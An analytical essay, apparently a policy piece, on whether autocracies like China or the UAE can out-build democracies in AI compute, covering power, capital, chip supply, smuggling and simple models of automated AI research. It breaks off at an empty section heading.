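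Power is cheap in the regions where the Chinese government wants data centres. Global Times reports a price of 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour in Inner Mongolia, less than half the price around Beijing or Shanghai. In one flagship project there, wind and solar farms supply a computing cluster without using the public grid. The first phase has a generating capacity of 360 megawatts, but its expected output of about 700 million kilowatt-hours a year averages only 80 megawatts, less than half of what Horinger's chips need.

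Cheap power is also a limited advantage. In the Carnegie model, an American data centre spends less than 5% of its revenue on electricity, and companies should be willing to pay at least double the American electricity price to open a year sooner. But abundant power lets China run inefficient chips. An H100 in a large cluster draws about 1.25 kilowatts, so Horinger uses about 1.7 times as much power as an H100 cluster would for the same compute. This would be a serious handicap in a country short of electricity, but China can pay for the extra power.

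The United States is short of electricity in the places where developers want it. In 2023 a new power source took five years on average to connect to the grid, up from less than two in the early 2000s. Large transformers take two to five years to arrive, and GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, is sold out through 2028. Developers therefore put smaller generators on site, which can save a year or more but costs more and pollutes the surrounding area. xAI ran turbines at its Colossus 1 site in Tennessee before regulators issued formal air permits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that without on-site power, American timelines would look more like Germany's.

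### Local opposition and the Texas pause

American developers have also been able to avoid states where regulators are slow or residents object, but this is becoming harder. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centres. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium, though it is unlikely to pass.

Texas matters most, because its favourable rules are one reason the American average is so low. Its grid operator, ERCOT, has typically connected projects in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the country. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting for a connection. He cited grid reliability, water supplies and the interests of local communities, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*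 (2026). ERCOT stopped its first group study of large power users the same day and paused approvals to switch on data centres of 75 megawatts or more.

On 21 September Abbott also ordered the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres, according to the trade publication DCD (*Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*). Three days earlier, DCD reported that the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres, had voted to pause new applications.

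The halt to environmental permits ended in mid-November, but the grid pause apparently continues. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reported no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had resumed connections. ERCOT is due to file two audit reports by 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners are to discuss them a week later. If the pause ends soon afterwards, the affected projects will have lost four or five months.

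Many projects are exempt from it. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) lists three exceptions: data centres under construction that already have approval to connect, those that generate their own power without using the grid, and those in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's territory. Much of the queue was also speculative. In August the queue held requests for more than 474 gigawatts, about five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met, and the chair of the utility commission had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". In September ERCOT provisionally put 204 projects, totalling 66 gigawatts, in its top tier. Even that is large compared with the little over 100 gigawatts that AI data centres worldwide will probably use in 2030.

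A longer or wider pause would matter more. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay moves the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Three of those four are democracies, so much of the investment that left the United States could still go to democracies. The pause would help China only if it delayed American developers so much that total compute outside China grew more slowly.

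The episode also shows that democracies sometimes slow building deliberately, not only as a side effect of their procedures. An elected governor quickly stopped the projects by directive because voters were unhappy with them. Xi Jinping has also warned against disorderly expansion of data centres, but residents of Inner Mongolia cannot vote him out over their water supply.

### Capital

China plans to spend far less than American companies do, even though the state's ability to direct money should be an autocracy's great advantage. Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reports that Beijing is drafting a plan to spend about $295 billion over five years, or $59 billion a year, on a network of data centres that state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would mostly run. The four largest American spenders, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, plan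 to spend about $725 billion in 2026, about twelve times the yearly Chinese figure.

The comparison exaggerates the gap. The Chinese figure leaves out private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, and the American one includes some spending on other things. Adding planned investment in the power grid would raise the Chinese total to at least $735 billion. Building is also cheaper in China, but the saving is limited because chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the cost of a data centre. However, the Chinese plan is still in early discussion, and it calls for at least 80% of the technology to come from Chinese suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on Huawei's best chip of 2026 buys less than a third as much arithmetic as one spent on Nvidia's B300, although the two may be level on how fast they can move data in and out of memory.

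The one real advantage of public money is that it can continue when investors lose confidence. American companies can spend so much because shareholders and lenders expect AI to earn it back, so a slump could stop that spending abruptly. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI, so private investors there have less reason to fund a comparable expansion. The Chinese government could fund it anyway, but it would have to borrow most of the money, and Bloomberg notes that government debt is already forcing cuts elsewhere.

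China's government has put more than $150 billion into the semiconductor industry since 2014 and added as much as $47.5 billion in 2024. This spending has not been enough to give China a supply of advanced chips.

### Chips, and why memory holds back Huawei

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China's output of AI chips was 1–4% of American production in 2025, and expect 1–2% for 2026. American companies design most of the chips counted as American, but Taiwanese factories make many of them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) compares the largest designer in each country. On assumptions that favour Huawei, it estimates that the company's chips will provide 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

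A newer estimate is close to this. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, last updated in September 2026, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so the totals are 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's share is just under 4%, or 6% at the top of Epoch's range. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory, its share could stay around 1% through 2028.

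The two main parts of an AI chip are the logic, which does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which keeps the logic supplied with data. Without enough HBM, the logic sits idle much of the time. HBM is made of several stacked layers of memory, and stacking them without defects is difficult. Export controls have cut China off from most foreign HBM.

Huawei got around this in 2026 partly by using up stockpiled memory. Epoch estimates that half of the year's chips use slower memory that China can already make in quantity. Another 430,000 use HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, mostly from Samsung, and 80,000 use HBM smuggled more recently. Only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. A third of the total depends on foreign memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out by the end of the year.

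Even the figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November 2026 that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. The leading candidate, CXMT, had reportedly begun "risk production" of a recent type, making chips before the process has proved reliable. Huawei is shipping chips with HBM under its own name, but it has not said who makes the HBM.

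Chinese memory production will grow, but Epoch doubts that this will close the gap. It expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives Nvidia about 99 times Huawei's output of computing power, so Huawei's output would be about 1% of Nvidia's. If Huawei could smuggle in ten times as much HBM as China produces, it would have eleven times as much memory, and its output would rise to about 11% of Nvidia's.

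Logic chips are the other weakness. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the Taiwanese process that Nvidia uses for its latest chips. SMIC also discards more of what it makes. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC wants to raise its output of advanced wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, fivefold in two years to 100,000 a month, and then to half a million by 2030. Huawei plans to make 750,000 units of its main 2026 chip, but that will still fall short of demand, and the price has reportedly risen by about 20%.

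Premise 3 is about how fast a country's stock grows, so we need to compare the output with the chips each country already has. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and Nvidia alone expects, on Epoch's figures, to add 23 million in 2026, which would more than double the world's stock in a year. Huawei's 880,000 would increase China's stock by less than a third if China has the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates, or by about half if it has only 1.8 million. Other Chinese chipmakers also add chips, as do Google and Amazon on the American side.

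China's official figures show its AI capacity almost tripling in the year to June 2026, but the world total grew about as fast. Epoch AI finds that Chinese companies' share of the chips owned by firms worldwide has fallen over time.

City governments still set ambitious targets. Deng (2026), in *China, long seen as the world's factory*, reports that the city of Beijing added 22,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second) of AI computing capacity in the first half of 2026 and wants to add 50,000 in the second half. Officials can order a building finished by December, but meeting the target also takes chips, which they can't get by that date if nobody has made them.

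Much depends on when the AI transition happens. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has told investors that a shortage of manufacturing capacity will be the main constraint on Chinese chips from 2026 to 2028 but should ease considerably within about five years, according to World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*, a Chinese-language account of Wall Street Journal reporting. The article also cites analysts who think China needs at least ten years to match today's extreme ultraviolet machines. If automated AI research arrives before 2030, China will probably still be short of chips. If it takes until the late 2030s, China may have both the chips and the electricity to run them, which would make premise 3 much more plausible.

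### Imports, smuggling and rented data centres

China can get more chips than it makes, and it does so in three ways.

China could import chips legally, because Washington has agreed to let Nvidia sell it the H200, which is about a generation behind Nvidia's best chips. No shipments had begun when Bloomberg reported on the investment plan, and Beijing is at least partly responsible for that. World Journal reports, citing unnamed sources, that regulators privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, and that Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned large users that anyone who refused Chinese chips was a traitor. Chinese leaders had reportedly taken offence when the American commerce secretary said that China would get only Nvidia's "fourth best" product. The preference for Chinese chips therefore slows the growth of the country's compute as well as splitting it into separate pools, so a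 ruler's power over companies can delay new compute as well as speed it up.

China has obtained a large amount of compute through smuggling. Epoch AI estimates the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China.

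Smuggling is hard to expand fast enough for China to keep its 14% share of the world's compute. Nvidia was due to make 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so China would have needed to add about 3.2 million of its own. Huawei's output covers little more than a quarter of that. The remaining 2.3 million exceeds the top of Epoch's range for all the compute smuggled in through 2025.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. When Anthropic published this in May, American export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The United States has since moved to restrict remote access too. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in how people see the problem, but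 the claim about Alibaba and ByteDance comes from the newspaper.

Without these routes, China would probably fall steadily behind in compute instead of staying within reach. But they also make the speed at which China adds compute depend heavily on decisions made in the United States, Taiwan and Malaysia.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE comes closest to fitting the premise that autocracies add compute faster. An American developer has to deal with several utilities, regional grid operators, regulators, landowners and local governments, whereas the Emirati government can give its utilities orders. In the Carnegie model, the resulting speed makes an Emirati data centre worth 3.5% more than an American one. The government also has a great deal of money and is backing a joint venture with France to build data centres for more than $30 billion.

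But the UAE does not make advanced chips, and since 2023 companies have needed an American licence to export them there. In November 2025 the United States Department of Commerce approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or the equivalent, to the Emirati company G42, subject to security conditions. That is about a third of the number at the Abilene data centre in Texas, which was running an estimated 100,000 chips of the previous generation a month later. So however quickly the UAE chooses to build a data centre, the American government decides how many of these chips go into it. Many of the chips will also serve American companies, so fast Emirati construction may add to the compute of an American frontier project.

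The size of their power systems also limits how much compute the Gulf countries can add. Together they generated about 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total.

War has made the Gulf a riskier place to build data centres. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain, and its military has threatened OpenAI's site in the UAE. The war also disrupted ports that receive imported building materials. By one estimate, the price of insurance against war damage rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover.

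Phillips-Robins and colleagues left the war out of their main results and tested it separately. For a short war, they assume a six-month delay, 10% higher building costs, and yearly insurance premiums of 0.5% of the investment. An Emirati data centre is then worth 1.7% less than an American one. In a longer war, with a year's delay and double the extra costs, it is worth 7.8% less and the UAE falls to sixth place. These assumptions are guesses, as there is little good data on the conflict. But the results show that the Emirati lead was small, since a six-month delay and modest extra costs remove it.

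Democracies can also face attack, and Taiwan, a democracy that makes most of the best chips, is in greater danger than Texas. The United Arab Emirates is at a disadvantage because of its location and size, which would be the same under any form of government. Its advantages of cheap energy and a small population would also let it build quickly even if its government had to win elections.

### Growth under the two kinds of regime

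Economic growth across many countries might show whether autocracies are generally faster at adding capacity. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democratic after a slump, which makes a simple before-and-after comparison misleading, so the economists compared countries whose incomes had previously followed similar paths. They found that 25 years after a country became a democracy, its income per person was about 20% higher than it would otherwise have been. Investment, schooling and health also improved.

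The usual figures also overstate growth in autocracies. Luis Martínez estimates from satellite images that an autocracy reporting 7% growth has actually grown by about 5.2%. The exaggeration is larger in years when a government has more reason to want good numbers.

Together, the two studies make it unlikely that autocracies have a general ability to grow fast that would carry over to AI. They are much less informative about a race that lasts a few years. A gain of 20% over 25 years is about 0.7% a year, which is tiny compared with the growth of a chip stock that triples in a year. The gain also comes partly from better schools and health, whose benefits take decades to appear, whereas a government can finish a data centre in two years.

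Averages over many countries also don't show how much depends on the leader. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of those deaths was unrelated to the economy. Growth changed noticeably after an autocrat died, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, but not after a democratic leader died. An autocrat could therefore add compute much faster than the average, or much more slowly by refusing available chips.

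## Why extra compute matters more once AI does AI research

While people do AI research, a project can have more chips than good ideas to test on them, because researchers can design only so many experiments in a week and good researchers are slow to hire. According to the fourth premise, automation removes this limit. A project could use some of its chips to run AI researchers and the rest to test their ideas, so more chips would mean more researchers and more experiments. Anthropic expects this to turn an advantage in compute into an advantage in algorithms, and then into "a durable lead in AI itself". The company is discussing the American lead over China, but the same reasoning would apply to an autocracy with more chips.

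*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why research labour might stop being scarce. The world's human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times faster. The growth in AI work comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better algorithms, which cut the compute needed for a given performance by about two-thirds a year. Once AI systems do as much research as people, total research effort will therefore grow at roughly the AI rate. The paper grants that progress would speed up less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. AI research may be one of those fields, because developers test many of their ideas by training models.

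### A model with two inputs

Let R be research input, the total useful effort that a project puts into improving its AI. It depends on L, research labour, which covers the thinking, coding and analysis, and on K, experiment compute. Assume constant returns, meaning that doubling both L and K doubles R. If the two have equal weight, a simple formula is

R = √(L × K).

When people do the research, L is fixed in the short run. Doubling K then multiplies R by √2, or 1.41.

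When AI systems do the research, the project buys its labour with compute. Let C be all the compute it devotes to research, s the fraction that runs AI researchers, and a the amount of research labour that one unit of compute supplies. Then L = a × s × C and K = (1 − s) × C, so

R = C × √(a × s × (1 − s)).

Doubling C now doubles R, because the extra chips can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. This is the simplest form of the fourth premise.

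The result doesn't depend on the square root. It holds for any elasticity of substitution, the number that measures how easily research labour can replace experiment compute. Call it σ. If σ is 0, research needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels. If σ is 1, the square-root formula applies. If σ is above 1, plenty of labour can make up for a shortage of compute. The general formula is

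R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Starting from equal amounts of labour and compute, extra compute multiplies research input as follows.

| Elasticity σ | People do the research, compute doubles | People do the research, compute rises fivefold | AI does the research, compute rises fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.24 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 2.62 | 5 |
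| Unlimited | 1.5 | 3 | 5 |

Automation makes extra compute more valuable in every row. It makes the most difference when labour and compute are hard to substitute for each other, because without automation, extra chips are then nearly useless to a project that is short of people.

### How long a lead five times the compute gives

Doubling research input less than doubles the speed of progress, because teams working in parallel duplicate one another's work and a project's hundredth idea is usually less promising than its first. Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of research input. With automated research, a project with five times its rival's compute has five times the research input, so it progresses √5, or about 2.24, times as fast.

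If the two projects start level, then after a year the rival is where the leader was after 12/2.24 = 5.4 months, or about 6.6 months of the leader's progress behind. If people had done the research in both projects, five times the compute would have made the leader only 1.5 times as fast, and the rival would be 4 months behind. Automation therefore lengthens the lead by about two-thirds. The size of the lead is sensitive to the assumed diminishing returns. If speed were proportional to R itself, the rival would be 9.6 months behind.

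The 6.6 months don't change if ideas become harder to find. Both projects face the same difficulty at the same stage, so the rival still follows the leader's path at the same fraction of its speed. But the leader's systems will get only slightly better in that time if progress is slowing down, and could get far better if it is accelerating.

The example assumes that both projects automate research on the same day and that their stocks of compute stay fixed for a year, whereas the world's stock has recently tripled in that time. It also assumes that all their compute goes to research, although real companies have to train finished models and serve users too. Leaving out final training may matter less than leaving out service to users. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training took only 10% of OpenAI's research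 and development compute in 2024, with experiments taking the other 90%. The example also omits tasks that only people can do, experiments that take three months however many chips are free, and copying of the leader's ideas, each of which would shorten the lead.

The five-to-one ratio is close to that between the American and Chinese stocks of compute. On present figures, the fourth premise therefore favours a democracy, unless China concentrates its compute far more than the United States does.

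### Why better software could stall

The comparison so far varies compute and keeps software the same. The main dispute about automated research is over what happens when software improves and compute stays the same. Better software raises a, so the same chips do the work of more AI researchers and can improve the software further. People who expect a "software intelligence explosion" think this loop could drive ever faster progress without new chips.

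If software improvements increase a project's research labour a hundredfold while its experiment compute stays the same, the gain in research input depends heavily on the elasticity. Research input rises about thirtyfold with σ at 2 and tenfold with σ at 1. With σ at 0.5 it doesn't quite double, and no further increase in labour could take it past double, because the AI researchers would have far more ideas than they could test. The project could move chips from running researchers to running experiments, but if it had split them equally at the start, this would only raise the maximum increase from twofold to fourfold.

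A country with fewer chips might get far ahead by automating research first, but only if labour can replace experiments. Otherwise, software progress soon slows, and the country with more chips wins.

A head start can be valuable even against a much larger rival. Suppose a small project automates its research six months before a rival with five times the compute. On the assumptions above, the rival catches up about five months after automating its own research, whatever the elasticity, but by then the small project has had nearly eleven months of automated research. If experiments are the bottleneck, the small project won't have got far in that time, so its head start was worth little. But if software has been improving itself faster and faster, the small project may already have systems so powerful that being overtaken no longer matters much.

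Neither possibility does much to support the case for an autocratic edge. If experiments are the bottleneck, compute is decisive, but the leading autocracy has less of it. If they are not the bottleneck, an autocracy could win with less compute, but only by automating AI research first, and it would not owe that win to its control over compute. The fourth premise therefore helps an autocracy only if it already has the larger project or the earlier start.

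### What companies' purchases reveal

The elasticity, σ, is hard to observe directly. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) infer it from what AI companies buy. When compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute should buy much more compute per researcher. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the ratio of compute to staff should rise by σ%. They use 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024.

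Whitfill and Wu's main estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes labour and compute good substitutes. But this estimate treats a unit of compute as equally useful in every year, and an experiment that was informative about the models of 2018 may be far too small to tell researchers much about those of 2024. So they also count how many experiments a company could afford to run at close to the size of its best models. With this measure, the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The two estimates differ so much because compute became cheaper relative to wages, while experiments at the frontier became more expensive.

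The data are too weak to decide between the two. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wages come from sources such as job advertisements. Lacking better figures, Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute was one-third of training compute in every company and every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much compute as final training. Assuming a constant ratio also keeps the number of possible frontier experiments fixed in the data, which Whitfill and Wu warn could badly distort the lower estimate.

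The higher estimate is also uncertain. It drops to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 under a different way of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but their conclusion changes when the estimate falls below 1. Their model allows a software explosion above 1 if the returns to research are high enough, but below 1 only if ideas become so much easier to find as software improves that human researchers could have started an explosion on their own. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible.

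Counting experiments in this way also weakens the simple doubling result. If a country with twice the compute trains models that are twice as large, it can run no more frontier experiments than before. Its research will not necessarily speed up unless it deliberately keeps its models smaller than its chips allow.

### Where past algorithmic progress came from

Another approach is to ask how much past innovations depended on compute. By one well-known estimate, better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations were responsible. They removed recent improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute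 needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested innovations made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate effects.

Most of the missing progress seems to come from innovations that are worth more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of several sizes using the LSTM, the standard design until about 2017, and the transformer, the basis of today's language models. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about one twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the scale of training in 2023, they estimate that switching to the transformer made training about 350 times as efficient. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data made it another 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these two changes account for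 88% of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

If this is right, large developers have gained much more from algorithmic progress than small ones. A developer training at the 2023 frontier would have gained a factor of about 3,400, while one using a millionth of that compute would have gained a factor of about 20. Extra compute would make better algorithms more valuable, whether people or AI systems discovered them. A project with a fixed stock of chips would get less from automated research than the historical trend suggests.

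However, the factor of 350 comes from a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and frontier models have many thousands of times more. Small errors in the measured trend would change the factor considerably. The study also doesn't cover the years after 2023 or recent methods such as reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because their compute was growing. With a fixed stock of compute, developers might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university researchers do now.

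Discovering an algorithm can take much less compute than using it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute needed to develop 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical operations. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic innovation in rival states.

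The computing power behind a typical innovation has been more than doubling each year. If that continued, the median innovation of 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, a tiny part of China's stock, so a shortage of chips would still not prevent Chinese researchers from making discoveries of this kind. But Barnett counts only the experiments in the published papers that introduced each innovation. He leaves out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, and everything that companies keep secret.

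The transformer illustrates both findings. Its inventors ran their experiments on a single machine with eight chips, but the full benefit appeared only in training runs hundreds of times larger than all their experiments combined. A country with few chips could make such a discovery and still gain less from it than a rival with many. It could also overlook the discovery, because such innovations may look unremarkable in small tests, as Gundlach and colleagues point out.

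### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no increase in compute or staff. In their model the answer depends on the product of three numbers:

return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1: the return to research, the effect of better algorithms on AI capability, and the effect of capability on research effort. The return to research is estimated at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The effect of better algorithms is about 6.5 when capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The third number must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the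 index must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

The actual increase has probably been smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, brought no clear gain in engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff, surveyed about another recent model, estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

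Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the gain, and labour is only one input to research. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and they believe the effect is growing. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but may become so soon.

The calculation also leaves out the feedback from revenue. Better AI brings in more money, which buys more chips, which are used to build better AI. This loop is slower, but it depends on paying customers, and American developers have far more of them than Chinese developers do.

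*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a newer analysis, comes closer to predicting an explosion. Tadepalli objects that the usual models treat quantity as a substitute for quality, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI systems can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research they do per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the project has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

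Tadepalli measures capability by the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, using data from the evaluation organisation METR. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. The length AI systems can manage has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still requires people. He attributes just under half of the growth in task length to software and the rest to increases in training compute.

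An explosion requires the compute needed for a given piece of AI work to at least halve each time cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli estimates that it slightly more than halves, a return of 1.07, where anything above 1 is enough. The corresponding return for capability is 3.45. When he varied his inputs over the range of published evidence, both returns were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He stresses that this isn't a probability. Most of the uncertainty he could trace to a single input comes from the rate of efficiency progress, existing estimates of which differ by a factor of about ten.

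Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute that tests their ideas, an omission that matters especially for the contest between countries. His results therefore describe what might happen if experiments were never the bottleneck. If σ is close to zero, as the lower of Whitfill and Wu's estimates suggests, the loop could stall even when both of Tadepalli's conditions hold.

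An acceleration could also be brief. AI systems are likely to help most with the parts of research where results are easy to check, and some of those parts have little room for improvement. As Cunningham and colleagues note, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast. In a METR test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors improved the same program at a cost of about $2,500 per 1% of extra speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly.

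### How much AI research is automated so far

AI systems have improved quickly at the component skills of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a system must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. Choosing a question worth asking is harder, but there is some evidence on judgement too. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from half the time for Claude models from 2025.

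Companies are also using more compute for AI labour. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must have started below 1% to grow that much, so the growth rate alone doesn't show how large it is now.

Anthropic has tried to measure directly how much of its AI research is automated. It sorted its model research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time, and used its own models to rate how automated each was. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic has published only overall shares, as Tadepalli notes, so outsiders cannot check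 which tasks it counted as automated.

Part of the reason may be that faster coding moves the bottleneck elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the steps that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get. If coding took 40% of a project's time and became instantaneous, the project would be at most 1.67 times as fast.

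OpenAI makes a similar claim about its own systems. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical, and argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that OpenAI's results on real research tasks have been flat.

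The two-input model gives a rough estimate of how much partial automation increases the advantage of extra compute. This estimate takes Anthropic's 26% at face value and assumes that compute supplies 26% of research labour by weight, while a fixed human staff supplies the rest. With σ at 1 throughout, doubling compute would multiply research input by 1.55, compared with 1.41 when people do all the research and 2 when AI systems do. A rival with a fifth of the compute would be 4.8 months behind after a year, compared with 4 months with no automation and 6.6 with full automation. The figures for partial automation err on the high side, because work that Claude leads still takes up supervisors' time.

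## Whether a compute lead lasts and becomes power

The fifth premise is that a country's lead from compute lasts and turns into power. People often treat three claims as one: more compute gives a country better models, its models stay better, and better models make it richer or stronger in war. A country could lead in models for years and gain little power from it, or lose that lead within months while it still had most of the world's chips.

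### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic makes all three claims in its May 2026 paper on 2028. The company has a commercial stake in them, since it competes with Chinese developers and wants the US government to promote exports of American AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* points out that the paper came out during Donald Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls.

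Anthropic's argument starts from the feedback between compute and algorithms, which it expects to strengthen once models do the research themselves. It puts the American lead at several months or more. It considers Chinese developers very talented, but thinks they have stayed this close only by smuggling or renting American chips and by copying American models. It says the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if Washington stopped both the chip access and the copying.

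In the first scenario, Washington does so. When American companies release a breakthrough model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI and strengthen their computer networks. Other countries join the stronger side, which enlarges the market for American AI.

In the second scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open. China still makes few advanced chips and its models are still a few months behind, but it adopts AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba also sell poorer countries cheap, adequate AI that runs on older chips. In Anthropic's bad outcome, then, the United States keeps its lead in chipmaking but gains too little from it. This fits the company's view that model quality is the most important of four fronts but is not enough without the other three, which are adoption at home, sales abroad and political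 stability.

Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. In the simple model of automated research above, a project with 11 times its rival's compute progresses √11, or 3.3, times as fast, so its lead grows by about 8.4 months a year. A project that starts six months ahead would be 12 months ahead after about nine months and 24 months ahead after a little over two years. In this model, Anthropic's range is possible only if AI has already taken over the research and the rival can copy nothing.

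### How far behind the followers are

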